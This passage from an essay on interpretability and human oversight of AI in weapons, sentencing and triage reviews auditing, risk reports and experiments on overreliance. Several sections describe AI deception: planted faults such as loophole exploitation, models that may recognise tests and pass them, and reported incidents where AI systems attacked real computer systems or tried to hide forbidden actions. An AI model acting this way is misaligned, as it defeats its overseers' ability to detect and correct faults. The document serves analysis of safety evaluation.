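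Two accounts of how a drone's model works can match on every tested input but differ on what the drone would do in the next town. The tiny network had only four possible inputs, so all correct accounts had to match on every output. A drone has practically unlimited inputs. One account might be that it reacts to long objects, and another that it reacts to long objects held by crouching people. Only the first would predict danger to a farmer standing upright with a hoe. Engineers who know both accounts can at least stage that scene and see how the drone reacts. It is unclear how far the result from the tiny network applies to large networks, which have many more candidate explanations but also many more ways to test them.

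### Searching for a planted fault

Auditors can look for faults in a model instead of trying to prove that it is safe. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

This is better evidence than a heat map that looks sensible, because the organisers knew the right answer and could check the auditors' findings against it. But the auditors knew there was something to find, whereas a regulator inspecting the court's system doesn't know that and has to decide when to stop looking. Interpretability tools also require access to a model's internal activity, so an auditor cannot use them if the manufacturer only lets the auditor submit case files and read the resulting sentences.

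A clean audit is also weaker evidence than one might hope. Suppose one in ten sentencing systems has a serious hidden fault, and an audit finds three-quarters of such faults without raising false alarms. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are faulty and the audit misses 25 of them, so about 2.7% of the 925 systems it passes are faulty. That is much better than 10%, which is a good reason to hold audits, but it is still far above one in 10,000. The share of faults that real audits find is also unknown, because audits are tested on planted faults, and people can plant only the faults they think of.

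### Interpretability as a safety test

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hopes for much more thorough audits, a "brain scan" for AI with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again. He bet strongly that this would work within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He thinks this understanding would also help developers set the limits on behaviour that a certificate needs.

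Finding most problems may be enough for a company that wants to improve its next model, but the problems that remain matter more to a person whom a drone might mistake for a fighter. Amodei himself thought in 2025 that governments should not yet require such scans, because it was unclear what the law should make companies do.

Neel Nanda, who has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, does not expect current lines of research to yield highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise" (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025). He still wants to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes because they work despite being simple. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, concluded that we cannot tell which models, if any, people should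 trust to operate military equipment autonomously.

How much it helps to use several checks depends on whether they miss the same faults. Two checks that each miss a quarter of faults will together miss one in sixteen if their misses are unrelated, but may still miss a quarter if both fail because the model recognises that it is being tested.

Nanda was writing about machines far more capable than people, which might try to hide their aims. A system that only ranks two patients has less opportunity to deceive anyone, so his pessimism may not fully apply to it. Such a system can still kill people through ordinary faults, like the liver score's treatment of cancer.

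Since then, the research teams at both of the largest companies have moved closer to his position. In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and others announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not write down and finding the causes of misbehaviour after it happens.

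Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know why the model acted as it did. Researchers may well get good at explaining past behaviour without being able to certify a model in advance. But they can use the causes they find to design tests for later models, much as air-crash investigations lead to new checks on aircraft.

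### Low risk because of limited ability

Developers already publish something like a certificate, a report in which they argue that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

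Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They relied only on Anthropic's report, and the company could have blocked publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

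METR had wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), including extensive private data from Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews concern catastrophes, not wrongful prison sentences, but their reasoning is relevant to any delegation. It is reasonable to trust a weak system that nobody has put in charge of anything because it can't do much harm. That reason doesn't apply to a military drone, since the army has armed it and wants it to be as capable as possible. A certificate based on a model's weakness also stops being valid when developers succeed in improving the model.

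Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the danger of losing control over AI is premature given the state of the science. Companies do not make standard claims that outsiders could check, and a model that scores well on a safety test may have learned only to pass that test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and auditing, along with evaluators who work inside the companies. The two positions are compatible if the laws allow methods to change, but a regulator who issues certificates before the methods exist could give people false confidence.

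### Claims a regulator could consider

Some useful guarantees do not require anyone to understand the network. Engineers can place an opaque model inside a short, readable program that blocks certain outputs. It could stop the drone from firing outside a marked area or after a set time, and stop the court's system from exceeding the legal maximum. The woman's six-year sentence would pass that check, because the check limits how bad a decision can be but does not ensure that the decision is right. The claims people care about most tend to be harder to support, as in the table.

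| System | Claim | Do current methods support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | It never fires outside a marked area | Largely. Engineers can check a simple blocking program, but an enemy may falsify the location signal |
| Weapon | It holds fire when people surrender | In part. Trials cover the gestures and surroundings that testers thought of |
| Weapon | In a new town, it mistakes a civilian for a fighter less than once in 10,000 encounters | No. The trials are not representative, and no proof covers such a network |
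| Sentencing | No sentence exceeds the legal maximum | Yes. A simple program can enforce it |
| Sentencing | The defendant's neighbourhood does not affect the sentence | In part. Engineers can remove the postcode, but other entries may reveal the same thing |
| Sentencing | The printed reasons are the real ones | No. Engineers can test a few reasons by editing files, but not guarantee all of them |
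| Triage | Its survival predictions are accurate for common illnesses at this hospital | Yes, with enough recent cases, until the patients or the treatment change |
| Triage | They are equally accurate for rare diseases | No. There are too few cases, though a well-tested mechanism could provide some evidence |
| Triage | It has no hidden preference for patients who cost less | In part. An audit may find such a preference but cannot show that there is none |
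| All three | The certificate still holds after an update | Only for the claims that engineers have checked again on the new version |

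## Experiments with people: catching errors and accepting machine decisions

A hospital that cannot certify its system for rare diseases may still want to use it, provided a doctor reads each output and overrules the bad ones. This safeguard works only if the doctor notices the bad outputs, which explanations are supposed to help her do. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving people advice that the researchers knew was wrong. Others have asked whether explanations make people more willing to let a machine decide at all.

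### Clinicians and a biased model

In the best-known medical experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read about patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. Advice from a reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the advice came with a heat map.

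The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One of them gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, from 73% unaided to 61.7%. The heat maps revealed the bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. But accuracy with the heat maps was 63.9%, still 9.1 points below the unaided level, as The Hospitalist reported. The improvement from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

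Jabbour had expected the clinicians to notice such obvious faults. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model. To catch the error, a clinician had to see that the colours lay on bone, work out that the model was using the bone to estimate the patient's age, and conclude that the advice was worthless. A written explanation such as "this model diagnoses pneumonia in anyone over 80" would have made those steps unnecessary, but the study did not test explanations of that kind. It is therefore good evidence against relying on heat maps but weaker evidence against explanation in general. The study was also an online survey with no real patients, and clinicians who know more about such images might have done better.

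Heat maps may not add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two scores was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

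Some positive results cannot show whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so explanations that made them accept all advice would have raised their scores as much as explanations that helped them think about it.

### A model that anyone could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested a much clearer kind of explanation. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came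 from how the researchers presented the model.

The explanation was the whole model, so this is about as close as an experiment can come to a fully explained system. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model understood it better. Their guesses of its predictions were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. But they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

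They also did worse when the model made a serious mistake. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high as a result. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than those who could not, even though the weights showed where the error came from. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The effect was absent in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimate before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth when a message warned participants that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that seeing the weights overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. A court could copy both remedies by having the judge write down her own sentence before seeing the model's output and by flagging unusual cases.

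Buijsman suspects that explanations fail because they don't improve understanding. This fits many of the studies he reviews, in which people who saw explanations could not predict the AI's outputs any better. It fits the apartment experiments less well, because the explanation did improve understanding there and people still failed to catch the mistake. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* also found that people can rely too much on readable models, even after it accounted for what they believed beforehand.

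### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations have reduced overreliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For some participants it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

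In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the path as without it. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, those who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the difference by how much effort the path saves. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the path saves little effort. Solving a large maze is tedious, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is fairly easy.

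The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") helped no more than no explanation, because checking them took too much work. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. In another study, a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, rather than one cent, also reduced overreliance. People seem to check more carefully when more depends on the answer, which gives some hope that hospital staff would check a machine's advice carefully.

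A path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it lets people check the answer without solving the maze themselves. Some grave decisions allow similar checks. If a drone marks the object it has identified as a rifle, an operator with time to look may see that it is a pipe. A judge can quickly check whether a defendant has two earlier convictions, but not whether they determined the sentence or whether six years is right. A doctor can check the blood values behind a prediction, but nobody can yet check whether the patient will recover. The maze AI also never gave a wrong answer with a path that looked right, whereas the explanations of real models can be convincing but false.

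Explanations may help less directly, by making people reconsider. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. Some who would have been wrong on their own reached the right answer after seeing the explanation of a wrong AI prediction.

Another approach is to force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. A hospital that adopted these measures might catch more of its system's mistakes and overturn more of its good decisions.

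### When better advice makes people careless

The effort of checking is also at the centre of Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the recruiter study that Buijsman cites. Its mathematical model can be put simply. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and checking costs her *C*. Dell'Acqua assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, so it is worth 1 − *C*. If she thinks the AI's advice is right with probability *P*, following it is worth *P*. She therefore checks only if

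*P* < 1 − *C*

If *C* is 0.1, she checks a system that is right 88% of the time and ends up with no errors, but she does not check one that is right 92% of the time and so accepts all its errors. The more accurate system therefore leads to worse decisions.

An explanation could lead her to check more or less. If it made checking easier and reduced *C* to 0.05, she would check the better system too. If it only sounded convincing and raised her confidence in the weaker system to 95%, she would stop checking that one. The large mazes seem to be an example of the first effect, but the apartment experiments suggest that clarity alone does not guarantee it.

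Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their résumés. Some had no AI, and others had AI advice they knew was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He did not vary whether the advice came with an explanation. Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each résumé and made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% system.

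The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort. He also thinks the recruiters relied on the better system too little, since they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all its recommendations.

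### People and AI together

Collins's complaint fits a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

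When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The table gives examples of both patterns.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
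| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, in another experiment | 55.5% | 86% | 53.9% | Buijsman |
| Choosing job applicants, with the better AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% | Collins |
| Classifying images, with the AI deciding who handles each one | 67% | 75% | 84% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

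In the second experiment with hotel reviews, people failed to benefit because they trusted the AI too little. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, although the AI was right far more often than they were.

Explanations made no significant difference. People and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 standard deviations when people saw explanations and by 0.21 when they did not. But this comparison groups all kinds of explanation together, so it could miss the benefit of a few useful kinds among many useless ones. The experiments also varied so widely that their average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital.

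If a system is more accurate than its overseers, these results support letting it act alone, at least if only the number of right answers matters. Another alternative to ordinary oversight is to divide the cases. In the last experiment in the table, the AI kept the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and passed the rest to people. A hospital could do the same with diagnoses, although it would then be fully delegating every diagnosis the system kept.

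### Language models as advisers

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, simple formulas or simulated AI, none of which can generate fluent arguments for its answers. Buijsman describes a 2024 study by Spatola in which a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles. People who received only answers relied on the chatbot more than people who also received explanations, and they continued to do so after its answers got worse.

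*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) had less encouraging results. In its experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results may differ from the earlier ones because a reader can follow the steps of a puzzle, but can't check a factual claim without looking it up. A doctor who reads that a drug is safe for patients with kidney failure would have to look it up too.

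Training people to use a language model may not solve the problem. Buijsman reports a study of 758 business consultants, some of whom used GPT-4 on a task for which it lacked important context. Their answers were 23% worse than those of consultants without AI, and brief training made the decline larger.

Most of these experiments test people who have little at stake and know they are in an experiment. Participants also meet errors far more often than many real overseers would. The maze AI was wrong one time in five, but an operator supervising a drone that is wrong one time in a hundred might see no mistake for a week and stop checking. Trained professionals, however, have more relevant knowledge than online volunteers and more reason to use it. Still, the clinicians' failure with the biased models shows that expertise is not always enough, even without the time pressure of a command post.

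### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

Explanations could still matter if they made people more willing to accept a machine's decision. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies about decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred that machines not make these decisions, even when the outcome was good. This preference was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of experience, reduced the aversion somewhat, but it was hard to overcome.

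This suggests that the public objects to more than opacity, since a perfect causal account of the drone's software would not give the drone feelings. But Bigman and Gray did not test how people respond to such an account. A link between two attitudes also does not prove that one causes the other. Someone may say that a robot judge cannot think because she already dislikes the idea of one. The studies also predate the spread of chatbots, which may have changed what people believe about machine minds.

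### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

Nussberger and colleagues (2022) tested interpretability more directly in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In seven studies with 2,475 people, participants wanted AI to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But in those same situations, they put accuracy first when a more interpretable AI would be less accurate.

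Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, convened two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom. Each had 18 members of the public who met for five days, whereas survey participants usually answer within minutes. The jurors compared systems that differed in accuracy and explainability and voted on which they preferred for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and deciding whether to offer some offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution.

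The jurors favoured accuracy in the medical cases but gave explainability as much weight or more in the others. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others find and correct bias. These reasons apply more to a job applicant or an offender, who can act on an explanation, than to a patient having a stroke.

The jurors' view on allocating kidneys is relevant to the case of the single intensive-care bed. Choosing between patients is in some ways closer to sentencing than to diagnosis, but the jurors treated it like other medical decisions. They may have thought the best match saves the most life, or simply trusted hospitals more than police. With only 36 jurors, the votes can show which reasons people find persuasive after discussion but cannot measure national opinion.

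### Machines that reason like people

In a survey reported in the position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose among three hypothetical kinds of AI that were equally accurate. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its outputs. The second explained itself truthfully but reasoned in ways that might feel foreign. The third also explained itself truthfully and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

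A statistically significant majority chose the human-like AI in 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting. On kidney allocation, most participants called accuracy essential, and over a quarter called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information. When they compared more detailed versions, they ranked a human-like AI that nobody could adjust above an adjustable one with foreign reasoning, even though both were easy to understand.

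Participants therefore cared about what an account contained, as well as whether it was true and understandable. This fits the robbery case, where learning about the postcode gives the woman a new complaint instead of satisfying her. Keswani and colleagues also cite a study in which military medics were often unwilling to hand triage decisions to a colleague who favoured his own group, but would accept one who was somewhat more or less cautious than they were. A full explanation could show people whether a machine resembles the first colleague or the second.

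But the survey does not show that people would accept delegation. Participants could choose among machines or state no preference, but could not answer that a person should decide about bail. The descriptions covered an AI that "gives you a recommendation or makes a decision", which does not distinguish advice from full delegation. Participants were also asked to imagine using the system, not being the patient or the defendant. The phrase "a thoughtful, informed person" may have attracted some votes by itself.

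### Robot judges

In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked participants to read about legal proceedings and rate how fair they were. They randomly varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party affected had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. This let them measure how much each feature changed the ratings, which an ordinary opinion poll can't do.

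Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. A hearing and an interpretable decision each reduced the gap, and Chen and colleagues think such improvements might even eliminate it. Human courts can offer a hearing and clear reasons too, so these improvements do not make the two kinds of judge equal. But the findings suggest that people could see a court with an AI judge as fairer than a human court that offers neither.

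The human advantage seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and careful consideration than from doubts about whether the judge understood the person's point of view. This fits poorly with the idea that defendants need judgment by a fellow human, and with Bigman and Gray's finding about machine minds. If people distrust AI judges mainly because they expect more mistakes, good evidence of accuracy might reassure them. But participants were reading about somebody else's case, and a defendant facing six years in prison may care more about who is judging them.

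### Acceptance and legitimacy

Even if everyone accepted robot judges, that wouldn't show that using them was permissible. People can accept a sentencing system because they don't know that it uses postcodes, or because its mistakes fall on others. Majorities can also reject a practice just because it is unfamiliar.

Public acceptance still has some moral importance. Chen and colleagues start from research showing that people obey the law partly because they regard its procedures as fair, so a court that most people think unfair may be less able to do its work. Sparrow's argument from revulsion at killer robots also depends on public attitudes. The robot-judge experiments suggest that explanations could soften such attitudes somewhat in courts, but they don't show how people would feel about killer robots.

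A survey cannot give officials the democratic authorisation that Lazar requires. A citizens' jury comes closer, because its members hear evidence and have to defend their views to one another, and a legislature could consider its verdict. This helps with courts and hospitals, because most defendants and patients belong to the public that was consulted. But an army that surveyed its own citizens about the drone would not learn whether the people in the town below accept it.
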